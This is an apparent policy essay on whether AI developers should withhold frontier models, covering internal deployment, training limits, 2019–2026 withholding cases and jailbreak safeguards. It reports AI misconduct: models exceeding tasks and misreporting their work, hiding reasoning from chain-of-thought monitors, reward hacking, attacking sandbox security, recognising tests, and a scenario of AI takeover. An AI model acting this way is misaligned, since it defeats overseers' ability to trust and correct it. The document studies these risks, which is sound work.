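It describes a cycle in which a company deploys a model internally, both for staff to use and to do AI research by itself. With the model's help, the company builds a more capable one and releases it. If the new model has the goal of taking over and the ability to do so, it takes over. Otherwise, the company puts it to work on research too, and the cycle repeats.

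The catastrophe in *AI 2027* happens after a public release, but testing each model just before release would be too late, because the model that takes over gets its goals from an earlier one doing research inside the company. The earlier system, Agent-4, fully automates the company's research in late 2027 and builds Agent-5, which has goals its developers never intended. By December, Agent-5 is superintelligent and the heads of the company and the government defer to it. One of its descendants kills off humanity in 2030.

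A check at the point of release would probably fail, according to the note. A system able to take over may also be able to fake good behaviour in tests, or outmanoeuvre the people arguing about its release. Competition and the system's usefulness would push the company to release it. If the company still refused, the system might escape, or somebody might steal and release its weights. All this assumes a system far beyond human ability in some fields. One that only just outperforms experts may not be able to fool its testers, so a check before release could still catch it.

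METR, which evaluates AI systems, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that testing before release does little about model theft, and that an unreleased model can also cause a catastrophe if people inside the company misuse it. METR accepts that such testing makes sense if most of the harm would come from malicious customers or mass adoption.

Companies may have growing reasons to keep their best systems to themselves. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) point out that AI researchers are the scarcest workers at an AI company. A company whose model can do their job might gain more from using it than from selling it, and selling it would also let rivals use it. Stix and colleagues expect some of the most advanced systems to be used only inside the companies that built them.

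Internal models may also run with fewer safeguards. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe the "helpful-only" versions that companies often use for research, which comply with any request. An internal system may be able to change the company's code and start training runs, which no outside customer's chatbot can do.

Stix and colleagues roughly calculate how much faster research could go. They assume that better algorithms already cut the computing needed for a given level of performance threefold a year, and that an AI system doing research raises this to ninefold. At that rate, the company achieves a threefold improvement, previously a year's progress, in six months, because the square root of nine is three. They call this tripling the rate of progress, but progress is only twice as fast. Tripling the rate would mean a 27-fold improvement a year,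 with a year's progress taking four months.

Their argument depends more on secrecy than on speed. Because the gains come from software, the company would not need many more chips or data centres, which are the signs outsiders now watch for. Progress could therefore accelerate sharply without anyone outside noticing.

Some evidence suggests that companies have begun using AI to develop AI. OpenAI says that AI had meaningful input into the design of its latest models, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. However, the company attributes its faster progress in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation.

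### What the public loses when it falls behind

The AI Futures note describes an "internal-public gap" between the AI that insiders can use and what is available to everyone else. Mills's sources suggest that this gap is already wide. A wide gap makes it more likely that AI will advance faster than society can understand it and react. In *AI 2027*, only the leading company and a few senior officials see progress accelerate, while the public uses models that are months behind. This is partly why nobody acts effectively. The public also misses out on uses that could make the transition safer, such as better tools for research and settling disputes.

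A wide gap also concentrates power. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* predicts that a few dozen people would have to work out whether the latest systems were trustworthy. Company leaders and a few people from the US executive branch would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. If the systems were safe, the same small group would have unprecedented power and many temptations to keep it. For example, leaders who feared prosecution for earlier reckless decisions might ask their AIs how to avoid a trial.

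The post's author used to think openness would start a dangerous race, but now thinks the race is happening regardless and that China will learn of any secret project through spying. The Manhattan Project, for example, kept the atomic bomb secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. As a compromise, the post proposes that companies publish what their internal systems can do and why they consider them safe, and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use. The weights would stay private to keep them from terrorists.

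Giving ten thousand safety researchers access would be gated access on a large scale, so much of the secrecy could end without public release. The AI Futures note, however, expects access for selected partners to miss most of the benefits. It is probably right about power, since the researchers' access would not let ordinary companies and citizens use the system. But public access is also a limited way to spread power, because customers get no say in how the owner uses the model, and the owner can close their accounts.

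Advocates of open models therefore want people to have the weights. Ben Brooks makes this case in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). He observed that OpenAI had released an open-weight model partly because it was weaker than the closed one it launched two days later, and that Meta had begun talking about keeping its most capable models closed. If this became normal, he warned, workers, small businesses and public agencies would have to "rent their digital plows from a handful of companies", which he called digital feudalism. With the weights, people could inspect a model for hidden faults, adapt it to local needs and keep their data from its developer. Developers had already shared more than 140,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen.

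Brooks is complaining about paid services that anyone can use, so by his standards keeping the public out would be worse. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, adds that the universities behind many of the field's breakthroughs can hardly get access to state-of-the-art systems built on their research. Tech Policy Press reported that 35 large companies, including Microsoft and Palantir, also signed an open letter in July 2026 warning Washington not to over-restrict open-source software. Nvidia's Jensen Huang promoted the letter, though he has a commercial interest because people who download models need chips to run them.

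Brooks's case is weakest in its evidence on risk. He opposed restrictions until there was confident evidence of harm, and wrote in August 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. That claim has become less plausible since AI found nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel. He also accepts that open models are easier to misuse.

### Where delay still helps

The AI Futures note concedes that delay has benefits, but says they depend on the time horizon. Holding back the first models that could help someone cause a catastrophe probably reduces the risk of misuse in the short term. Over roughly one to five years the effect is unclear, because gradual release shows people the risks and lets more defenders use the models. Over longer periods, the note says delay is likely, though not certain, to be harmful. By then the worst weapons may come from technologies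 that superintelligent systems invent, and society's general readiness would matter more than any particular defence.

On these timescales, most of the benefit of withholding comes early. Keeping a system built at the start of 2030 from the public until the end of 2036 would take seven years, and for most of those years delay would be doubtful or harmful, according to the note.

Biology is a partial exception because attack is probably easier relative to defence there than in hacking, which favours caution. But a developer can train a model to refuse dangerous biology questions without hurting many defenders, whereas someone repairing software often needs the same information as someone attacking it. If those refusals work, a company could block the dangerous biology answers and release the rest of the system, and the public would still have an above-expert general system.

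According to the note, perhaps the biggest drawback of early release is that it helps rivals. Competitors can use a public model to automate their own research, or train on its answers. Either would bring dangerous systems closer and shrink the leader's advantage, leaving the leader less time to be careful. Developers might reduce the problem by blocking use of their models for frontier AI research, which Anthropic has begun trying to do. The note's guess is that the benefits of release still outweigh this drawback, but it does not estimate either.

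It also considers always keeping public models well behind, so that defenders have the largest possible advantage. This would need great discipline and cost a lot of revenue. If the public models then improved suddenly, people would be less prepared than if they had seen each step.

The note tentatively concludes that companies should not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use. For models close to automating AI research, it recommends that companies release each one before using it for research. By the same reasoning, it argues that Anthropic should have released Claude Mythos soon after training, and it raises concerns about the US government's restrictions of June 2026 because they held back release without slowing development. It acknowledges that delaying release might be a step toward delaying development, but says that people who support it for that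 reason should say so.

### Limits on training

Jakub Pachocki's proposal of November 2026 would apply before a system is finished. He wants developers to agree on limits based partly on log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. For a text of N tokens, the score is

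L = −(1/N) × the sum of ln p(token),

where p(token) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity itself is e^L. A score of 0.99 means that the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and at 0.70 it is choosing between two. Lower is better.

OpenAI tested its models on a fixed snapshot of company code that it had kept out of their training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, to about 0.91 for GPT-4. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw large jumps in the models' hacking and mathematical abilities, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve long-standing open problems. Pachocki expects more such jumps between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. He also warns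 that a rapid series of advances in this kind of training could come as soon as 2027.

Developers would stop at an agreed score until they reached a set milestone in monitoring. Pachocki's example of such a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He expects current auditing methods to become less effective as models improve, and models to get better at noticing when they are being tested.

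The scores are hard to compare between companies. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word, which lowers the average per token. Suppose two equally good models read the same passage and the logarithms sum to −120 for both. A model that splits the passage into 150 tokens scores 0.80, while one that splits it into 180 scores 0.67 and appears to have passed all the way through the range that worries Pachocki.

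Developers can fix this problem by dividing the total by the length of the text in bytes, which is the same for everyone, and OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for the difference would not be hard. Microsoft has published a comparable score, 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, but Microsoft uses OpenAI's way of splitting text and had permission to use OpenAI's test data. A wider agreement would need test data that rival companies could all use without training on it.

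The measure also covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Later training, which teaches it to reason and carry out tasks, can make it much more capable without lowering the score. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on OpenAI's graph despite being almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed nearly all the progress OpenAI made in that time.

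Pachocki acknowledges this weakness and has raised others, which Mint's *Explained* lists. One is that no model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows how low the error score can go. Near the minimum, a small improvement in the score would mean a large gain in ability, so it would be hard to know where to set a limit.

Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, argues that companies could worsen a model's score while barely affecting the abilities they care about. He also objects that research would continue during the pause, so better methods would accumulate and could be used once the pause ended or somebody stole them. He adds that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. If he is right, developers would either wait indefinitely or settle for a weaker milestone.

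Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Microsoft have backed the initiative. Anthropic had not published its scores when Mowshowitz wrote, possibly because securities law limits what it can say until 14 December, after its public share sale. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for developers to "pace the frontier", but the company wrote in its share prospectus that this call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

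A training limit would affect public use only indirectly. If it kept development below expert level, there would be no above-expert general system for the public to use. If developers passed that level anyway, the limit would not stop them from selling what they built.

Some proposals would both limit research and increase public use. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, suggests the US government could require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results they publish. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. Another option is to let companies use a model for AI research only if they finished training it at least nine months earlier. This would probably reverse the gap between internal and public models, because companies could sell a new model during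 the months when they couldn't use it for research. Auditors would need extensive access inside the companies to enforce either rule.

### Calls for a halt

Davidmanheim would start by stopping all training until developers agree on rules. The AI Futures Project includes a mandatory pause among its options but sees it as a stopgap. Companies could be required to use all their computing power to serve customers, which would end frontier training but let them keep earning money from existing models.

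In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, organised an open letter calling for a pause on developing AI more powerful than GPT-4. More than 33,700 people signed it, according to Sentience Institute, but developers went on to train much stronger models.

Surveys suggest that many Americans would support a halt. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a poll of 2,000 US adults taken that autumn, in which 64% thought superhuman AI should either never be developed or not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable. The same share wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI. For expert-level AI, 17% wanted it never to be developed, and another 40% wanted a halt until it is proven safe. Only 5% wanted development as quickly as possible. Most respondents did not expect to get their way. According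 to the full report (Future of Life Institute, 2025), very few thought expert-level AI would never be developed, and half thought it would come with minimal safeguards.

These figures need some caution because the institute campaigns for the policies it asked about, and few people would reject the condition "until proven safe". The poll also asked about developing such a system, not whether companies should use it while the public can't. Respondents rated concentration of power among the strongest reasons against developing advanced AI. In a Pew survey that the institute cites, 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. People with these views might well oppose a company keeping an above-expert system for itself.

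### The reply from defenders of withholding

Defenders of withholding can accept that internal use is dangerous but object that release increases a separate risk, misuse by the public. If one person in a million would use a powerful system to attempt mass harm, a service with 100 million users would have about a hundred such people, while a gated programme with 10,000 users would most likely have none, even without vetting. Brooks himself accepts that closed access and filters measurably reduce several kinds of risk at OpenAI and Anthropic.

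Releasing a model also does not by itself make internal use safer. The company can still run the same model on its own research, with fewer safeguards than its customers get. Public use may reveal faults that the company missed, but selected researchers could find many of them too. The objection to release is strongest in biology, where one successful attack could kill a great many people and most members of the public cannot build defences. It is weaker in hacking, because the people who maintain ordinary software need good tools as well.

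A government could address the worry about secrecy by inspecting companies without giving the public access to their systems. Kwon and Casper point out that US nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data, while AI regulators can't independently find out which internal systems exist. Stix and colleagues propose that companies limit which employees can use their strongest systems, set up a board to oversee internal use, and tell selected government agencies what those systems can do. These measures would make withholding safer, but the public would still depend on a few companies and officials to use the systems in the public interest.

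## How long developers have held models back

Developers have held models back several times, but the public usually got a comparable or better model within months. The best-known early case is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, so it published a small version first and larger ones in stages. Other researchers built similar models in the meantime. OpenAI published the largest version that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

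The other cases below are from 2026.

| Model | What the developer held back | Stated reason | How long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | The largest version | Fake news, spam, impersonation | 264 days, from 14 February to 5 November 2019 | OpenAI published it |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | The whole model, except for approved organisations | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | 105 days from first internal use, or 63 from the announcement | Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on 9 June |
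| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | The whole model at first, then only its most advanced hacking abilities | "Critical" rating for hacking ability | 27 days from the first public warning to the launch on 3 September | OpenAI judged its new safeguards sufficient |
| Unnamed OpenAI model | The whole model | None published; it had a key role in the Hugging Face attack | No end date; OpenAI had deactivated it by 1 September | Nothing |
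| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | The whole model | It exceeded its instructions and misreported its actions | For good, but a successor came out 50 days later | GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it on 17 November |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | The whole model, except for vetted partners and government work | Testing, and a head start for defenders | About two weeks from 30 September | Google opened it to paying customers |
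| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Only the version with the fewest refusals on hacking | "Critical" rating for hacking ability | No wait for paying customers after the announcement | Does not apply |
| Research models at Anthropic and OpenAI | The whole models | Doubts about control, according to unnamed staff | Unknown, and continuing in late November | Nothing yet |

The table omits any model that a company kept secret, so it may understate how long developers can hold models back. Some of the shorter gaps may be little more than the ordinary wait between finishing a product and selling it.

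### Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a developer keeping a strong general model from paying customers. Early in training, Anthropic saw signs that the model would be unusually capable. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's test results, the company for the first time held a 24-hour review before letting staff use a model widely, to make sure it would not damage the company's computer systems. Internal use began on 24 February 2026.

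Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public mainly because of its skill at hacking. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, quotes Anthropic's comparison with its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working attacks. Mythos Preview also found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

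On 7 April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, a programme that gave about 50 organisations access to the model so that they could repair their software. Partners included Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation. The terms limited partners to cybersecurity work, so even they could not use the model as a general assistant.

Anthropic expanded the programme on 2 June to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. It wrote that a general release would need much stronger safeguards against hacking, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built. Seven days later, it released Fable 5 to the public. Either the safeguards were closer to ready than Anthropic had implied, or they were weaker than it had said a general release would need.

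Anthropic's staff had a Mythos-class model for 105 days before the public did. Anthropic did not announce it for the first 42 of those days, and approved partners then had access for up to 63 days before the public. *Beware delaying public deployment* instead counts four months of withholding by late June, because Anthropic still had not released Mythos Preview itself. But Anthropic had said in April that it did not plan to make that model generally available. Its goal was to let customers use models of the same class once it had suitable safeguards. The release of Fable 5 is therefore the better end date for the restriction on public access, even though the US government soon ordered Anthropic to suspend access to it.

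The delay gave defenders time to find flaws, and partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones by June. However, Anthropic said the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking, disclosing and repairing them, which takes people longer. A commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* pointed out that hundreds of millions of devices with built-in software can't easily be updated. The 63-day delay was probably long enough to find many of the worst flaws but not to fix them everywhere.

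### OpenAI and Google, August to November 2026

OpenAI's case began on 7 August, when it told Axios that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its forthcoming model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. Three days later, OpenAI gave vetted defenders a less restricted version of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

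Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous abilities, a model meets the "Critical" threshold for hacking if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets, given only a general goal. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the threshold and said its safeguards were now good enough for release. It published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) two days later.

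Under OpenAI's framework, a Critical rating requires stronger safeguards but does not rule out a public release. Mowshowitz points out in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (thezvi) that OpenAI has no higher rating for hacking. The rating delayed Astra for a few weeks, though OpenAI may have begun holding the model back before the public warning.

OpenAI then went further, announcing on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model sometimes went beyond its assigned task without asking and sometimes misreported what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it used outside tools when this was unsafe. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls the decision a rare case of a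 major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. It reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, though OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, did not identify them.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out 50 days later, and it is not clear how far OpenAI had solved the problem. According to OpenAI findings quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether a model follows its developers' intentions, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Inaccurate reporting was one of the reasons OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. Because the baseline was GPT-6 Astra, these findings do not show whether GPT-6.2 is better than the shelved model.

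Google's restriction was the shortest. Google launched Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September through Fairwind, a programme that vets organisations and bars them from sharing their access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. Thousands of Google's employees were already using the model. Tulsee Doshi, Google's product lead for Gemini, said starting this way gave the company more confidence and put the model in defenders' hands as soon as possible, according to Voice of Sikkim's *Google Gemini 4 Argon Unveiled*. Google had said from the start that paying customers would come next. They got access two weeks later, but users of the free service did not, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. This looks more like a staged product launch than an attempt to keep a dangerous system from the public.

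### Delay, shelving and lasting restriction

A developer can delay a model, shelve it, or try to keep every model as capable as that one from the public. Only the last would keep above-expert general systems from the public. Developers delayed GPT-2, GPT-6 Astra and Argon. They shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and, according to Fortune (2026), an unnamed model that OpenAI deactivated after the Hugging Face attack. Mythos Preview is a mixed case because Anthropic kept it off general sale but released another model of the same class.

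No developer is known to have kept a general level of capability from the public for even a year. Shelving one model does little to achieve this, because the next may be just as capable or more so. OpenAI withdrew one update, but before the end of the year it still sold GPT-6.2 Astra, which was clearly stronger than its last public model, GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 on an index of general ability from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, and GPT-6 Astra scored about 57, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026).

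The closest thing to a lasting restriction covers only hacking. Since April, Anthropic and OpenAI have reserved their least restricted help with hacking for approved users. OpenAI tightened this with GPT-6.2, planning to offer the version with the fewest refusals only to a small, separately approved group. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* still warns that making models as capable as Mythos Preview generally available carries risks. But customers can buy the models' engineering, legal and scientific abilities, so these restrictions are attempts to block one kind of use rather than to exclude the public from the models.

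Access has also widened quickly after each launch. The week after GPT-6.2 Astra came out, OpenAI began adding a version of GPT-6.2 to ordinary ChatGPT for paying subscribers, according to Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*. OpenAI rates that version Critical for hacking too. It began offering this level of ability in ChatGPT, with safeguards, less than four months after warning about it. OpenAI had not said when free users would get GPT-6.2, but in October it had given GPT-6 to all 1.2 billion ChatGPT users.

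Falling prices have widened access too. GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's cheaper model, matched GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index 75 days after Astra's launch. It cost $1.01 per task, compared with $6.24 for Astra.

The longest delay in the table that ended in public release was 264 days, for GPT-2. To keep a system built at the start of 2028 from the public until the end of 2036, its developer would have to withhold it for 3,288 days, more than twelve times as long. Past behaviour does not rule this out, since no developer has yet had an above-expert general system and the stakes would be higher. But it would require more restraint than any company has yet shown.

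### What it costs to hold back

A company that withholds its best model still has to pay for it. By Epoch AI's count, Anthropic's third-quarter spending on computing and infrastructure ran at almost $40 billion a year. A company that withheld its best model for a year while spending at that rate would have to cover the bill with money from investors and sales of older products.

Investors may also become less patient. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November, and OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion after postponing its own listing until 2027, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Valuations this large depend on very fast sales growth. A board could defend a delay of a few months as protecting the company's reputation, but a delay of several years would be much harder to justify to shareholders.

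Rivals add to the pressure because they keep releasing models while a developer holds one back. While OpenAI was selling GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook it on some coding tests and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon overtook it on the Artificial Analysis index. By the time OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, Fable 5.2 scored 65 on that index. Without the new model, OpenAI would have been about eight points behind instead of three.

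Google also competed on price, launching Argon at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists the new Astra at $8 and $40 after a 20% price cut, so the previous Astra had cost five times as much as Argon. A developer in this market can lose customers even when its best product is available to buy.

A change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy reflects this pressure. Earlier versions of the policy, which sets out how the company will manage the risks of more capable models, included a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company that follows this rule pauses only when it has relatively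 little to lose by pausing. If several companies did the same, none of them would have to pause in a close race, which is when each has the strongest reason to neglect safety.

The new policy took effect on 24 February, the day Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview. It concerns development rather than release, and Anthropic says it did not require the company to keep Mythos Preview from the public. Anthropic therefore restricted the model by choice, just after loosening its written commitments. This shows that a company can hold a model back without a rule, but the policy did not oblige Anthropic to keep doing so.

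Developers have nevertheless made some expensive decisions. Anthropic gave up general sales of its best model for two months and promised Glasswing partners $100 million in free use, although its actual cost was that of running the model for them. It also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back a larger training run until 28 August. In September, it paused training of its most capable models again and had only recently resumed by mid-November.

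Some of these decisions also had commercial benefits. Willison noted that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create excitement about it, though he thought Anthropic's caution was justified. Sceptics quoted by InfoQ suspected that Mythos Preview might be too expensive to sell widely. Anthropic could also use the model throughout the delay, so it kept much of the model's value despite losing sales.

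GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence of restraint than it first appears, because OpenAI had good commercial reasons to fix its faults. Businesses don't want software that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. Jain described a trade-off in which a model that gives up less easily on hard tasks may also be more likely to overstep its limits. A harder test of restraint would be a model that does exactly what its customers ask and is dangerous because some of them would ask for terrible things. The restriction of Mythos Preview comes closest to that, and it lasted two months after the announcement.

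### Staff who doubt that the next models can be released

On 24 November 2026, Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release the most powerful internal models. Her sources said these models had been difficult, and sometimes impossible, to control in internal tests.

They gave two main reasons. The first concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and earns rewards for passing tests. More capable models are better at earning rewards by cheating, which can include getting round safety rules. The second concerns chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people check a model's written reasoning. According to the sources, the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version to satisfy the people checking it.

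Some staff thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether. A third proposal was to keep the models internal and give outsiders only products built on them. This is the closest any leading developer is known to have come to considering a permanent bar on public access. But researchers also warned that using and testing the models internally carries risks, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

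In their replies, neither company promised to adopt the internal-only plan. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the first stage of a recent model's training to improve security. It also said it is responsible for how it trains and uses models, as well as which ones it releases.

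Mills's sources are unnamed and her account includes no test data, so readers can't tell how often the models misbehaved, how serious the failures were, or whether both companies had the same problems. Worried employees may also be more willing to talk to a reporter, so the article doesn't show how common their views are among staff. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* adds that the report gave no response from executives to the claim that they might put profit before safety.

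Published test results are mixed. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests, which fits what the sources described. Earlier results were more encouraging. In one set of tests, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the security systems around them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. However, Mowshowitz argues that GPT-6 Astra was already very good at recognising when it was being tested, often without saying so. If he is right, it may have avoided cheating partly because it recognised the test.

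## Whether refusals, filters and monitoring hold on a public service

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, once each company judged its safeguards good enough. Only those safeguards stop paying customers from using hacking abilities that the companies consider too dangerous for general sale. The safeguards have become much harder to defeat since early 2025, but testers still find ways around them.

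### What each layer does

Refusal training teaches the model itself to turn down harmful requests. To measure how well this works alone, Anthropic switched off the other safeguards on Claude Fable 5.1, the September 2026 update of Fable 5, and sent it harmful requests in seven languages. The model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of them. With the standing instructions that Anthropic adds to conversations on its consumer site, the figure was 99.53%, so failures fell from about one request in 19 to one in 213. The grading was strict, and many of the failures were answers that discouraged drug use but included practical detail.

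People who want dangerous help often disguise their requests, which makes them harder to refuse. On a set of hacking jailbreaks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try again. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of twenty worked would be 83%. Real attempts aren't independent, because a method that fails once will often fail again. Even so, a model with this refusal rate needs other safeguards.

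A model also can't check what users say about themselves. Anthropic found that the model behind Fable 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, another recent Anthropic model.

Classifiers work independently of the model's own judgement. Anthropic screens for hacking in two stages. A probe, a small calculation on the activity inside the model, checks all traffic and flags anything that looks related to hacking. A separate language model then examines the flagged conversations, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block a request. On most of Anthropic's products, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers blocked requests instead.

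Account monitoring looks for patterns that a single conversation doesn't reveal. OpenAI is stricter with accounts it considers risky, and says Astra's safeguards are better at using context from several conversations. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days, including that of business customers, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. Monitoring often detects misuse only after the model has answered, and someone whose account is closed may be able to open another.

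Identity checks deal with that problem, but companies mostly reserve them for customers who want fewer restrictions.

### One model, two products

Anthropic and OpenAI use these layers to sell the same model in two forms. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards, as do Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

| Model | What anyone can buy | What approved users can get |
|---|---|---|
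| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Fable 5, which hands hacking requests and most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 without the hacking filters, at first for Project Glasswing partners |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Fable 5.1, which will look for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs | Mythos 5.1 with looser biology filters, and later looser hacking filters |
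| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Astra with standard safeguards | Fewer refusals on security work |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | GPT-6.2 Astra with stricter limits on hacking | Fewer refusals on security work |

The difference between Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, the public product, is large in the blocked areas. When Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 a set of known Firefox flaws to exploit without the browser's full defences in place, it built working attacks in 245 of 250 trials. Fable 5.1 has the same ability, but its filters reacted to every hacking test the company ran, so it performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on those tests.

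OpenAI controls access through Daybreak, its range of cybersecurity products. It describes two levels of approval. Individuals and organisations can apply for Daybreak Blue, which reduces refusals on models such as GPT-6 Sol. Daybreak Red does the same for the stronger GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, but is open only to organisations, with a few exceptions. OpenAI considers applicants' identity, their intended use and how much they could strengthen security more widely. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval. Approved customers may not resell their access or build it into their own products, and some safeguards still apply to them.

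Using a third model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval. According to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*, researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox, all of which Mozilla rated high-severity. OpenAI monitors the model continuously and accepts connections only from network addresses it has approved.

OpenAI has widened access slowly. When it announced its plans for Astra in September, it said a small group of testers, including the US government, would get the model's full hacking abilities. It planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue once it was confident in the model, according to Fortune. At the end of November, Blue approval alone still didn't give users those abilities. OpenAI has a commercial reason to keep the restriction, because it sees sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue. A company can probably sustain this kind of restriction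 for longer than one that stops it from selling the whole model.

But these safeguards restrict only a few subjects and leave the model's other abilities open to the public. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions with Fable 5, the public model, never fell back to Opus 4.8, and in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5.

Better safeguards may lead developers to release models to the public sooner, as they did with Fable 5. A developer without reliable filters would have more reason to keep its model private.

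### How much effort a jailbreak takes

The most detailed public evidence concerns Anthropic's filters meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the original design. Developers write a "constitution" that defines harmful and acceptable content, and use it to generate many training examples. They then train one classifier to check requests and another to check answers as the model writes them. When a new threat appears, they can change the constitution and retrain the classifiers.

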